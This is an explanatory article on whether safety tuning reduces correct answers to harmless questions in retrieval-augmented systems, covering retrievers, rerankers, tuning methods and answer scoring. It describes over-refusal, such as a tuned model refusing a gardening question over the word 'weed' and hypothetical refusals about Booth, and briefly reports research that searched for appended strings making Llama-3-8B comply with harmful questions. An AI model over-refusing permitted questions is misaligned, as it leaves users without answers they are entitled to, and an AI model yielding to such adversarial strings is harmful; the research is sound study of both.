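# Whether safety tuning degrades factual question answering in retrieval-augmented systems

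## Safety tuning and question answering from retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a few retrieved passages of text along with each question. Companies use RAG to let a model answer from their own documents, or from sources newer than the model, without retraining it. The models in these systems have usually also had safety tuning, which is further training meant to make them decline or safely handle harmful requests, such as requests for malware or bomb-making instructions. Ideally, this tuning would not affect how well a model answers harmless questions, such as one about a historical figure's hair colour. Whether it does is unsettled, and there is little direct evidence.

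### One question through the system

The benchmark comparison *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) includes the question "What color was john wilkes booth's hair?" Booth was the actor who shot Abraham Lincoln. The Wikipedia article on Booth contains the expected answer, "jet-black".

A component called the retriever first searches a large collection and picks candidate passages, which are short pieces of documents, often single paragraphs. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) split the English Wikipedia into 20,464,398 paragraphs, and their retriever took five for each question. Some systems add a reranker, a second and usually more precise model that reorders the candidates and keeps the best few. For the Booth question, a good result would be five paragraphs about Booth, at least one of which mentions his hair.

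Software then assembles the prompt. The template that Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used is typical and very short. It opens with an instruction to answer from the contexts provided, adds "Use only the information given in the contexts to answer the question", and then lists the passages and the question. An and colleagues write the whole step as a formula:

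r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

Here q is the question, D the set of passages, i the instruction, and ⊕ the template that joins them into one input. G is the reader, the language model that generates the response r. Because the reader receives everything as one text, a violent sentence in a passage can affect its behaviour just as one from the user can.

The reader outputs "jet-black", or perhaps a full sentence containing it. A program or a second language model compares the output with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong.

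Without the passages, the formula becomes r = G(i′ ⊕ q), where i′ is a different instruction, and the reader has to rely on what it learned in training. This is called closed-book answering. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) compared it to an exam for which the student must memorise everything beforehand, and compared answering with access to a collection to an open-book exam. Their largest models, with around 11 billion parameters, correctly answered roughly a third of one standard question set.

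Models answer far more questions correctly when given a passage that contains the answer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 1,000 harmless questions to five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered 4 to 10 percent correctly closed-book and 82 to 92 percent with an oracle passage, which is a passage known to contain the answer and supplied directly by the tester. Much of a RAG system's task is therefore to find the right passage and restate what it says. Models still draw on memory, however. When An and colleagues gave models five random passages and told them to use nothing else, one model, Phi-3-Medium, still answered 28.8 percent of the questions correctly.

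### How safety tuning works

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses so that it does what users ask. Safety tuning uses much the same training methods with different data.

The simplest method of safety tuning is supervised training on examples. Developers collect harmful requests, write or generate the response they want, and train the model to reproduce it. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of about 900 harmful and 100 harmless queries, sampled at random from an earlier dataset called SafeChain. The tuned models are large reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, so the examples contain reasoning too. Each chain opens with a sentence that restates the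 problem. For a harmful query, this is followed by a verdict beginning "I think this instruction is harmful because" and a fixed line saying that the instruction needs no further consideration. For a harmless query, the verdict is that the instruction is harmless, and the ordinary reasoning continues to an answer. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on this dataset takes about an hour on one graphics card.

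Safety tuning with other supervised datasets trains rather different behavior, so a finding about one dataset may not hold for another. DirectRefusal, which In and colleagues used for comparison, replaces the reasoning with a short statement that the model should not answer. SafeChain keeps the long reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model and only screens the examples with a safeguard model.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on ratings of its own responses instead of on example answers. The model writes responses to a prompt, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. When the ratings are based on human preferences, people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that predicts those choices. If the prompt asks for malware, raters following their guidelines would choose a refusal. When the ratings are based on rules, developers describe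 the proper response to each kind of request, such as a brief refusal without a lecture for malware and a full answer for chemistry homework. A program or another language model then grades each response against the rules.

Direct preference optimisation uses the same pairs of responses but skips the reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, training minimises

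−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy of the starting model, σ the logistic function, and β a setting for how closely the model must stay to the copy. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the frozen copy as the baseline for both. A safety pair might consist of a malware request with a refusal as y⁺ and working code as y⁻. Developers who worry about needless refusals can add harmless questions with the pair reversed, so that the helpful answer wins.

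An and colleagues say that developers design current safety training mainly for settings without retrieval. A typical training example is a bare request, whereas a RAG prompt is an instruction to summarise several paragraphs. If refusal training carries over poorly to RAG prompts, it gives weaker protection there, but any damage it does to answers to harmless questions may also be smaller.

Safety tuning comes after or alongside instruction tuning, and developers of chat models often mix the two, so comparing a raw model with its chat version measures the effect of everything the developer did in between. A clean test needs the untuned model, meaning the same model just before the safety tuning under test, though it may well have had some earlier safety training. In and colleagues got such pairs by tuning released reasoning models themselves. *Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl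 and colleagues, 2025) instead compared each of four safety-tuned open models with an "uncensored" variant in which someone had disabled the refusals. Disabling refusals is a further change to the model, so an uncensored variant is at best a rough stand-in for the untuned model.

External filters, such as the classifiers Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, run beside the reader and flag harmful text. Indira Saravanan and Fraser list several places where a working system can apply such measures: the user's prompt, the retrieved passages, the output, the system's standing instructions, and the document collection itself. None of these measures changes the reader's parameters, so if a filter blocks the correct answer about Booth's hair, safety tuning did not cause the loss.

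### Refusal, abstention and over-refusal

A model refuses when it declines to answer because the request or the text seems harmful, and abstains when it declines because the information seems to be missing. Indira Saravanan and Fraser give an example of each, using Phi-4 and a single question about a method of causing fatal car accidents. Without passages, the model refused, replying "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request". With random passages about gardening, it abstained, replying that it had no information on the subject "based on the provided documents". They argue that only the refusal should count as safety, since a model that abstains might give a harmful answer once it is given a passage containing the missing information.

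A reader that doesn't answer a harmless question may be abstaining or over-refusing. If it responds to the Booth question with "The passages do not mention the colour of his hair," it is abstaining, which is correct if the retriever returned the wrong paragraphs. If it responds with "I can't discuss a person who carried out an assassination," it is over-refusing, which means refusing a harmless request. Maskey and colleagues apply the term to any direct or indirect refusal of a question with benign intent, whatever the passages contain. Their definition therefore covers a refusal of the Booth question, even though almost any passage about him will describe a murder. A single word can also cause an over-refusal. One safety-tuned model that In and colleagues examined refused to say where to buy something to weed a garden with, which they attributed to the word "weed".

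Not all authors use these terms the same way. An and colleagues report a high refusal rate for Google's Gemma-7B on harmless questions, but these responses were often incorrect statements that the documents contained nothing relevant, which count as abstentions under the definitions above.

A safety tax is a loss of ability on harmless tasks caused by safety tuning. "Alignment tax" is the broader term for losses caused by any alignment training. An over-refusal also leaves the user without an answer, but it may not reflect a loss of ability, because the same reader model might answer correctly if the question were worded differently.

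### The question and its reverse

The question is whether the same reader gives fewer correct answers after safety tuning than before it, on the same harmless questions and with the same passages. With G₀ for the untuned model, G₁ for the tuned one, and n questions, the quantity of interest is

Δ = (1/n) Σ [ c(G₁(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)) − c(G₀(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)) ]

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and the sum runs over the questions with their passages. A negative Δ means that the tuned reader lost more answers than it gained. Because both readers see identical prompts, this is a paired comparison, question by question. Fixing the passages matters more than it might seem. The web agents that Yu and colleagues tested write their own search queries, and in a system of that kind safety tuning could change which passages arrive as well as how the reader handles them. The test that In and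 colleagues ran comes close to the ideal: 100 questions, five passages for each, and readers of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters before and after tuning.

Researchers have given more attention to the reverse question, whether retrieval makes a model less safe. To test this, they ask the same model harmful questions with and without retrieved passages. An and colleagues put 5,592 such questions to eleven models, and most gave more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent. Yu and colleagues found that models tend to refuse less often when they have access to Wikipedia or the open web. Indira Saravanan and Fraser then distinguished passages that contain the harmful answer from passages merely on the same topic and from random ones.

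An answer to one question does not settle the other. A reader model too weak to extract anything from its passages would look safe in the reverse test but fail badly on harmless questions. Gemma-7B looked safe in this way in a study by An and colleagues. They included 445 harmless questions to check for this problem, but tested each model only as released, without an untuned counterpart, so the results cannot show what safety tuning contributed.

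### Natural Questions and TriviaQA

The harmless questions in these tests come largely from Natural Questions (NQ), a dataset that Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built from real, anonymised Google searches. An annotator saw each question with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. The annotator marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short answer of one or more entities, or marked that the page had none. The public release has 307,373 training examples and 7,830 development examples, and a further 7,842 are test data. Roughly 36 percent of the questions have a short answer, according to *ReQA* (2019), a retrieval benchmark built partly on the same data. The short answer is yes or no for about 1 percent of the pages, according to *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (2019).

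RAG studies generally use an open-domain version of NQ, in which the system gets only the question and has to find passages itself. The questions read like search queries, written in lower case and without much care. Roberts and colleagues reprint one, "who is the secretary of state for northern ireland", whose correct answer depends on the year.

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) took about 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then gathered evidence for them from web searches and Wikipedia, with an average of six documents per question. The questions are longer and contain more clues. One asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). A document counted as evidence if it contained the answer string, even if it didn't answer the question. A human annotator checked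 a sample and found the documents sufficient for about 80 percent of the questions with Wikipedia evidence and 75 percent of those with web evidence.

### Three views

One view is that safety tuning doesn't reduce accuracy, so the tuned reader finds "jet-black" in the passage about as reliably as the untuned model did. A second is that tuning causes refusals, so the reader declines to discuss Booth even though it could have found the colour. A third is that tuning weakens the ability to answer, so the reader misreads the passage and answers "brown".

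## How the passages are retrieved and reranked

A RAG system that searches all of Wikipedia has to narrow some twenty million paragraphs down to about five before the reader model starts. Most systems first use a fast method to pull tens or hundreds of candidates from the whole collection, then a slower one to rank them. If either step drops the passage with the answer, the reader model can't copy the answer from it, whatever its safety training.

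### Splitting the collection

Before any question arrives, software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. An and colleagues treated each paragraph of Wikipedia's June 2024 text as a separate document. Another common choice is blocks of fixed length, such as 100 words. Short passages keep the prompt small, but a cut can separate a fact from the words needed to find it. If the paragraph about Booth's hair refers to him only as "he", a search for his name may miss it. Long passages avoid that problem but mix several subjects and bring more irrelevant text into the prompt.

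The date of the collection also affects scores. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is close in date to the NQ reference answers. A 2024 copy names a different secretary of state for Northern Ireland, for example, so a reader model that repeats the newer passage is marked wrong.

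### First-stage retrieval

BM25, the method that An and colleagues used throughout, scores a passage by the question words it contains. For a question q and a passage d, the score is

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t,d) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t,d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) ]

where the sum runs over the words t of the question. Here f(t,d) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length, L is the average length, and k₁ and b are settings, often about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is a weight that grows as a word gets rarer in the collection, so "wilkes" counts for a lot and "was" for almost nothing. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the length term holds back long passages, which contain more words simply by being long.

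BM25 needs no training and is very fast, because its index only has to list which passages contain each word. Its weakness is that it matches words rather than meanings. The word "jet-black" adds nothing to a passage's score for a question about colour, and neither does the British spelling "colour" if the question uses the American "color".

Dense retrieval compares meanings instead. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers train it on questions paired with relevant passages, so that a question's vector ends up near those of the passages that answer it. The score is the inner product of the two vectors,

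s(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Some systems use cosine similarity, which also divides by the lengths of the vectors. The system computes all the passage vectors in advance. When a question comes in, it encodes only the question and looks up the passages with the largest inner products. E5, the retriever that Liu and colleagues used, works this way.

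A dense retriever can match a question about hair colour to a passage about "dark locks". But it represents each passage with a single vector, so if a paragraph on Booth's stage career mentions his hair once, the vector will mostly reflect acting.

ColBERT addresses this by keeping one vector for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each question token it finds the most similar token in the passage, and it adds up these maxima:

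s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ( qᵢ · dⱼ )

For the question tokens "color" and "hair", ColBERT finds each token's best match in a passage and adds the similarities, which are invented in this example. In a passage containing "jet-black hair", the best match for "color" might be "jet-black", at 0.7, and "hair" matches itself at 1.0, for a total of 1.7. In a passage about a lock of Booth's hair in a museum, "hair" again scores 1.0, but the best match for "color" scores only 0.2, so the total is 1.2. One phrase can thus give a passage a high score even if the rest of the passage is about something else. ColBERT still encodes questions and passages separately, so the passage vectors can be stored in an index, but the index has to hold a vector for every token.

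### Merging and reranking

Some systems run several retrievers and pool the results, because one may find passages that another misses. The retrievers' scores are not comparable. BM25 might give a passage a score of 14 and a dense retriever might give it 0.8, while a commercial search engine may return only an ordered list. The systems therefore remove duplicates and use a reranker to score every candidate on the same scale and order them.

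Many rerankers are cross-encoders, which take the question and one passage as a single text and output a relevance score. The tokens of the question and the passage affect one another's representations at every layer, so the score can depend on how "color" relates to "jet-black", or on whether "his" refers to Booth or to his brother. This usually makes cross-encoders more precise than encoders that process the passage alone, which have to compress it without seeing the question and may drop the detail the question is about.

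The same design makes cross-encoders slow, because they can't process any question-passage pair until the question arrives. A cross-encoder has to run 200 times per question to score 200 candidates, and would have to run more than 20 million times to score An and colleagues' full collection. With separate vectors, the network runs once, on the question, and the rest is simple arithmetic. The networks can also be large. *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares four ready-made rerankers that have between 304 million and 8 billion parameters.

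A system can also rerank with a second encoder that produces separate vectors for the question and each passage. This takes less compute, but the encoder doesn't process the two together.

An example with invented numbers shows how a reranker changes the order of passages. Suppose the first stage is a simplified BM25 that counts each matching word once, with "wilkes" worth 6 points, "booth" 4, "hair" 3, "color" 2 and "john" 1. The reranker is a cross-encoder that scores each passage from 0 to 1, and the system keeps two.

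| Passage | Matching words | First-stage score | First-stage rank | Reranker score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A museum displays a lock of John Wilkes Booth's hair | john, wilkes, booth, hair | 14 | 1 | 0.35 | 2 |
| John Wilkes Booth's parents and siblings | john, wilkes, booth | 11 | 2 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Booth on stage, with his "jet-black hair" | booth, hair | 7 | 3 | 0.92 | 1 |

The reranker moves the passage about the stage from last place to first, so the reader receives the passage that contains the answer. Without the reranker, the reader receives the passages about the museum and the family, and the right response is to abstain.

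### Keeping the top k and building the prompt

Keeping more passages (a larger k) makes it more likely that the prompt contains the answer, but it also adds text that may mislead the reader model. In Liu and colleagues' system, average accuracy rose with up to three documents per search query and declined from four onwards, which they attribute to the inclusion of less relevant documents.

The wording of the instruction can also vary. An and colleagues tried two versions, one that restricted the model to the documents and one that also allowed it to use its own knowledge. The instruction, the passages and their order are all part of the model's input, so a test of safety tuning has to hold all three constant.

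### Measuring retrieval

Researchers often score retrieval separately from the final answer. In question answering, recall@k commonly means the share of questions for which at least one of the first k passages contains the answer. Jin and colleagues instead use it for the share of all relevant passages that appear among the first k. Their best reranker put a relevant passage first for 91.2 percent of questions, but its recall@1 by their definition was only 32.0 percent, because a question could have up to five relevant passages and only one can come first.

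Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) rewards a system for placing the first relevant passage near the top:

MRR@k = (1/|Q|) Σ 1/rankᵢ

Here |Q| is the number of questions, and rankᵢ is the position of the first relevant passage for question i. A question with no relevant passage among the first k contributes zero. In the Booth example, if only the passage about the stage counts as relevant, reranking raises the reciprocal rank from 1/3 to 1 and recall@2 from 0 to 1. If a second question has its first relevant passage in second place both before and after reranking, the MRR over the two questions rises from 0.42 to 0.75.

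### Why good retrieval can still end in a wrong answer

Neither measure involves the reader, and neither does a retriever's own score, which reflects how well a passage matches the question rather than whether it answers it. For example, the museum passage shares four words with the Booth question but does not help answer it.

A model can fail a question even when a retrieved passage contains the answer. An and colleagues selected their 445 harmless NQ questions so that the reference answer appeared in at least one of the five retrieved passages, which makes recall@5 100 percent by the common definition. The eleven models still scored only between 42.5 percent (Gemma-7B) and 77.8 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Retrieval may have caused some of the failures, because an answer string can occur in a passage that doesn't answer the question. For instance, many paragraphs about Booth mention 1865,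 but not all of them say when he died. In other cases the model picked the wrong detail, declined to answer, or gave a correct answer in words that the scorer rejected.

Jin and colleagues' results show that a reranker with a better retrieval score can lead to worse answers. They gave every reranker the same candidates and passed the top one or three passages to a reader model. Qwen3-Reranker-8B put a relevant passage first slightly more often than the much smaller bge-reranker-v2-m3 (87.3 against 86.0 percent). But when Llama-3-8B answered NQ questions from the single top passage, its accuracy was 55.2 percent with the Qwen reranker and 61.5 percent with the smaller one. With Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, the figures were 56.3 and 64.2 percent. With three passages, however, Llama-3-8B did better with the Qwen reranker (68.8 against 62.2 percent), and Qwen2.5-7B did about equally well with either.

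Part of the mismatch may come from the unusual definition of relevance behind these retrieval scores. Jin and colleagues trained a small classifier on Llama-3-8B's internal activations to estimate how confident the model was of answering correctly. They counted a passage as relevant if it raised that estimate, rather than using human judgments of relevance. A reranker could therefore score well by favouring passages that made the model more confident without making it more accurate.

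Liu and colleagues also found that a passage's similarity to the question is an imperfect guide to its usefulness. In their system, the model extracts the useful parts of what it retrieves. When they instead kept the passages closest to the question by TF-IDF, a word-overlap measure simpler than BM25, the score on NQ fell from 0.470 to 0.383. Part of that drop probably comes from removing a step the model had been trained to perform, since using a separate language model for the extraction also lowered the score, to 0.407.

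### The ALTTRAIN pipeline and its origin

The most direct test of safety tuning in a RAG setting comes from In and colleagues, who call their tuning method ALTTRAIN. They gathered Wikipedia documents for their 100 NQ questions with ColBERT and the Bing search engine. A Sentence-BERT model then reranked the pooled passages, and the top five went to the reader model. The reranker was trained on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant.

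The pipeline comes from *Tree of Clarifications* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which aims to cover the different readings of an ambiguous question. For example, "what country has the most medals in Olympic history" could mean gold medals or all medals, and the summer or winter games. The system retrieves over 200 Wikipedia passages per question using ColBERT, as released by its developers, and Bing, which was added to make the passages more varied. Sentence-BERT reranks the passages, and GPT-3 writes out the possible readings with an answer to each. The system then treats each reading as a new question and reranks the passages for it, which produces a tree.

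Bing improved the results in tests by Kim and colleagues, who scored how well the answers inside a long response matched the reference answers. GPT-3 scored 31.1 with the first round of retrieval and clarification, 28.5 without Bing, and 25.6 without any retrieval. Bing, a live search engine, is also the hardest part of the pipeline to reproduce.

*Diversify-verify-adapt* (Kim et al., 2024) kept ColBERT and Bing but replaced the tree, which was slow. A language model first generates possible readings of the question, and the system then picks passages for each reading from a single pool of candidates. The paper also found that one ordinary round of retrieval returned passages containing the answers to every reading for only 34.6 percent of ambiguous questions, and to none of the readings for 15.7 percent. In the latter group, a model did better answering closed-book than with the retrieved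 passages.

Yeonjun In is the first author of both this paper and the ALTTRAIN paper, and the later test uses only the first part of the pipeline. Its description mentions one set of five passages for each question, but no guessed interpretations or tree. A pipeline from research on ambiguity is reasonable here because NQ consists of real search queries, many of them ambiguous.

Whether the reranker is a cross-encoder is not certain, but it probably isn't. Sentence-BERT's original design turns each text into a vector separately, and the system then compares the vectors. In *Diversify-verify-adapt*, In and colleagues say that they follow Kim and colleagues in using it, and their formula for the relevance of a passage p is an average of cosine similarities between separately encoded texts:

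S(p) = (1/n) Σⱼ cos( Enc(q̂ⱼ), Enc(p) )

where q̂₁ to q̂ₙ are the guessed readings of the question. Against this, Kim and colleagues call Sentence-BERT only the "backbone" of their reranker, and the ALTTRAIN paper uses the same word. The software library that grew out of Sentence-BERT also distributes cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO, so the description could fit one of those.

If the reranker does compare separate vectors, more of the 100 questions may have reached the reader without an answer in the top five passages. That would lower the scores of both tuned and untuned readers, but it would not favour either if both received the same passages.

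### How far the retriever alone moves accuracy

Liu and colleagues ran their system with two retrievers. Its exact-match score on NQ, the share of answers identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up, was 0.470 with E5 and 0.336 with BM25, a difference of 13.4 percentage points. By comparison, the average NQ accuracies that In and colleagues report for untuned and ALTTRAIN-tuned readers differ by 0.3 points.

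The gap between E5 and the word-matching method depends on the questions. It was 2.3 points on TriviaQA (0.615 against 0.592), while E5 led by 11.5 points on PopQA, another set of factual questions. The gap is probably smaller on TriviaQA because its questions contain extra clues, which give the word-matching method more words to match.

These figures don't carry over directly to a pipeline like ALTTRAIN's. The reader was a 3-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues had trained to search in several rounds, writing three queries in each. A weak retriever can hurt such a system repeatedly, because each round of queries builds on what the last one found. But the model can also search again after a failure, which a one-pass pipeline can't do. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the model for BM25. If they didn't, part of the gap may be due to the model having learned to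 write queries for E5.

The choice of reranker can also affect answer accuracy. When Jin and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with a single passage, its accuracy on Natural Questions ranged from 49.7 to 62.6 percent depending on the reranker, although every reranker chose from the same candidates.

### The case for fixed passages

If changes in retrieval can move accuracy by more than ten points, even a small difference in passages between two test runs could hide an effect of safety tuning or be mistaken for one. Suppose a tester retrieves passages for 100 questions to test the untuned model, and later retrieves them again to test the tuned one. The second time, the answer drops out of the top five passages for 5 of the questions. If both models get 80 percent of questions right when the answer is in the passages and 10 percent when it isn't, the tuned model is expected to give 5 × 0.7 = 3.5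 fewer correct answers. Its accuracy would then be 3.5 points lower because of the retrieval change, not the tuning.

An and colleagues searched for strings of text that, when added to a harmful question, would make Llama-3-8B comply. They held the five retrieved passages fixed during the search, and the strings worked well with those passages. But when the retriever ran on the question with the string attached, it returned different passages, and the same strings succeeded less often against the same model.

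A tester who runs BM25 on a saved copy of Wikipedia can repeat the search later, since the same software and settings should return the same passages. A live search engine such as Bing may return different passages a month later, because its operator can change the ranking at any time and people edit the pages it indexes. Nobody outside the company can restore the search engine's earlier state.

The safe procedure is to retrieve once, save the passages in order with the rest of the prompt, and give both models the identical text. Jin and colleagues applied the same logic one step earlier in the pipeline by giving all their rerankers the same candidate passages. Saving the passages also lets other researchers repeat the test and count how many questions could be answered from them.

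In and colleagues don't say whether they retrieved passages once per question for ALTTRAIN and reused them for every reader. That seems likely, because they tested 26 readers on the 100 questions, and searching again for each reader would have meant 2,600 rounds of retrieval instead of 100. If they did query Bing separately for each reader, some of the differences between readers came from the passages.

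If the model writes its own queries, as in the system that Liu and colleagues built, fixing the passages from the start would hide any effect of safety tuning on the queries. One solution is to run the test twice. In the first run, the safety-tuned and untuned models both search freely. In the second, both receive the passages that the untuned model found, so any remaining difference comes from how the models read them.

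## How answers are scored and refusals told apart from errors

After both readers answer the same questions from the same passages, the tester has to decide which answers are right. Safety tuning can change both the wording and the content of a model's answers, and some scoring methods are very sensitive to wording.

### Four ways to score an answer

Exact match gives an answer 1 point if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. *SQuAD* (2016), a widely used reading-comprehension benchmark, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Most scoring programs also ignore capitalization. If a question has several reference answers, matching any of them counts.

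Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It treats each answer as an unordered collection of words and combines two fractions:

P (precision) = shared words / words in the model's answer

R (recall) = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has several reference answers, its score is the highest F1 against any of them. The test score is the average over all questions.

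Containment gives 1 point if the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's answer. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader et al., 2023) calls this strict recall, because ordinary recall (R above) also gives credit for part of the reference.

In model grading, a language model receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and judges whether the two answers agree. *SciEGQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about scientific documents, instructs the grader to mark each answer correct or incorrect, accepting answers with the same meaning as the reference and rejecting any that contradict it or leave out required information. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a grader that uses a scale instead. It compares the two answers twice, in different orders, and gives 0, 2 or 4 points each time.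 The final score is the average divided by 4. Changing the order reduces any bias towards whichever answer comes first.

The table applies all four methods to the question about John Wilkes Booth's hair, with "jet-black" as the reference answer. The last column shows what a competent grader would decide.

| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Containment | Model grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-black. | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | correct |
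| John Wilkes Booth had jet-black hair, according to the passages. | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | correct |
| His hair was not jet-black but brown. | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | incorrect |

Removing the hyphen turns "jet-black" into the single word "jetblack". The correct sentence has nine words after "the" is removed, so its precision is 1/9, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.20. The wrong answer is shorter, so its F1 is slightly higher, and containment gives both answers the same score.

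Suppose an untuned reader answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, always with a bare phrase. Its developers then tune it on safety examples written in full sentences. The tuned reader gives the same 80 answers but puts 40 of them in sentences. Exact match falls from 80 to 40 percent, while containment stays at 80 percent. But containment favours long answers, because an answer that mentions several possible answers is more likely to include the right one. If tuning made a model's answers shorter, its containment score could fall for that reason alone.

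Differences in answer style can determine which model looks better. Adlakha and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B's chat version with FiD, a much smaller model trained on NQ, which had learned to give short answers like the references. On NQ, FiD scored 46.6 percent by exact match and Llama-2 scored 0.6 percent. By ordinary recall, Llama-2 scored higher, with 59.3 percent to FiD's 54.5 percent.

### How well the scores agree with people

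Exact match underrates even human answers. *SQuAD* reports that one person's answers, scored against those of others, got 77.0 percent by exact match and 86.8 percent by F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

Exact match and F1 are even less reliable for answers written by language models. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with human marks for 1,288 answers from eight models on four sets of reading questions. The average correlation with the human marks, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, counting an F1 of 0.5 or more as correct. Language models used as graders did better, with 0.85 for the best, Qwen 2.5 72B, and 0.65 for the much smaller Mistral 7B. Only one person marked each answer, so the human marks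 contain some errors too.

The Qwen grader was weakest on questions about people's jobs, with a correlation of 0.35 over 72 answers. One question asked which profession two people shared, and the reference answer was "actor". A model listed five professions, which the grader accepted and the human marker rejected.

A grader might also favour answers written by the same model, though comparing answers with a reference leaves little room for this. Ho and colleagues checked how often a model accepted its own answer when six other graders all rejected it. Among answers that failed exact match, this happened in 5.8 percent of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and in under 1 percent for three other models.

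The study by Adlakha and colleagues is older but includes containment. People judged 1,200 answers from four models, all to questions where the retrieved passages included the right passage. The rank correlation with their judgments was 0.27 for exact match, 0.47 for F1, 0.53 for containment, 0.60 for ordinary recall and 0.67 for GPT-4 as a grader. Exact match rejected 78 percent of the 961 answers people considered correct, but accepted only one of the 239 they considered wrong.

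More recent graders agree with people more than 90 percent of the time. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, the grader agreed with people on 92.7 percent of 300 answers. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, agreement was 92.8 percent on 3,313 list items. In *SciEGQA*, the majority verdict of five graders matched human judgment on 184 of 200 answers. *EnronQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about private emails, is the closest of these to a RAG test. One author reviewed 200 of the grader's verdicts and disagreed with only 4. The paper attributes this to the task being simple, since the grader only has to decide whether two answers match.

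Percentages like these can flatter a grader, because some agreement comes from chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If a reader is right 80 percent of the time, a grader that marks every answer correct agrees with people 80 percent of the time but has a kappa of 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of model graders, recommends a chance-corrected figure as the main result. Kappa was 0.79 in *ListQA* and 0.80 in *SciEGQA*, both good but clearly below the raw agreement of about 92 percent.

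A grader with 92 percent agreement misgrades about eight answers in a hundred. If the errors fall equally on the tuned and untuned readers, they mainly add noise and make the difference between the readers harder to see. If the grader is stricter with wordy answers, and tuning made the answers wordier, the errors show a loss of accuracy that isn't real. A tester can check for this by marking a sample from each reader by hand and comparing the grader's error rates.

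### Correct, wrong, refused or abstained

A score of 0 does not show whether the reader gave a wrong answer or none at all. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions whose answers are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third grade is still too broad for a test of safety tuning. In the version of the grading prompt that *Cortex* (2026) reprints, it covers cases where the model lacks the answer, refuses, or answers too vaguely, so a tester who uses this prompt can't tell whether tuning made the reader refuse more often or made it more careful about guessing.

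The test therefore needs four outcomes for each question: correct, wrong, refusal and abstention. The grader should first decide whether the response commits to an answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, counts any response that commits to an answer as an attempt, even if it also contains refusal language. By that rule, "I don't like to dwell on assassins, but his hair was jet-black" is a correct attempt. Conversely, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs its human markers to count a response as a refusal if it appears helpful but withholds the core information. A paragraph about the harm Booth did that doesn't mention his hair would count as a refusal.

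If a response doesn't attempt to answer the question, the grader looks for the stated reason. Some responses, such as "I can't help with that", don't give one. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* has a separate label for these, which is better than guessing the reason, as long as the tester reports how many there are.

### When an abstention is right

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) separates whether a RAG system's documents support an answer from whether its policy permits one. The system should answer if both are true, refuse if the documents support an answer but policy forbids giving it, and abstain if the documents don't support one.

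In a test of harmless questions, a refusal is always a mistake, but an abstention can be right or wrong depending on the passages. If the reader has only the passages about Booth's family and the lock of hair in a museum, it can name a colour only from memory or by guessing. The usual instruction forbids both, so abstaining is correct. If the reader has the "jet-black" passage, abstaining is a reading failure. The tester should therefore record whether the passages for each question contain the answer.

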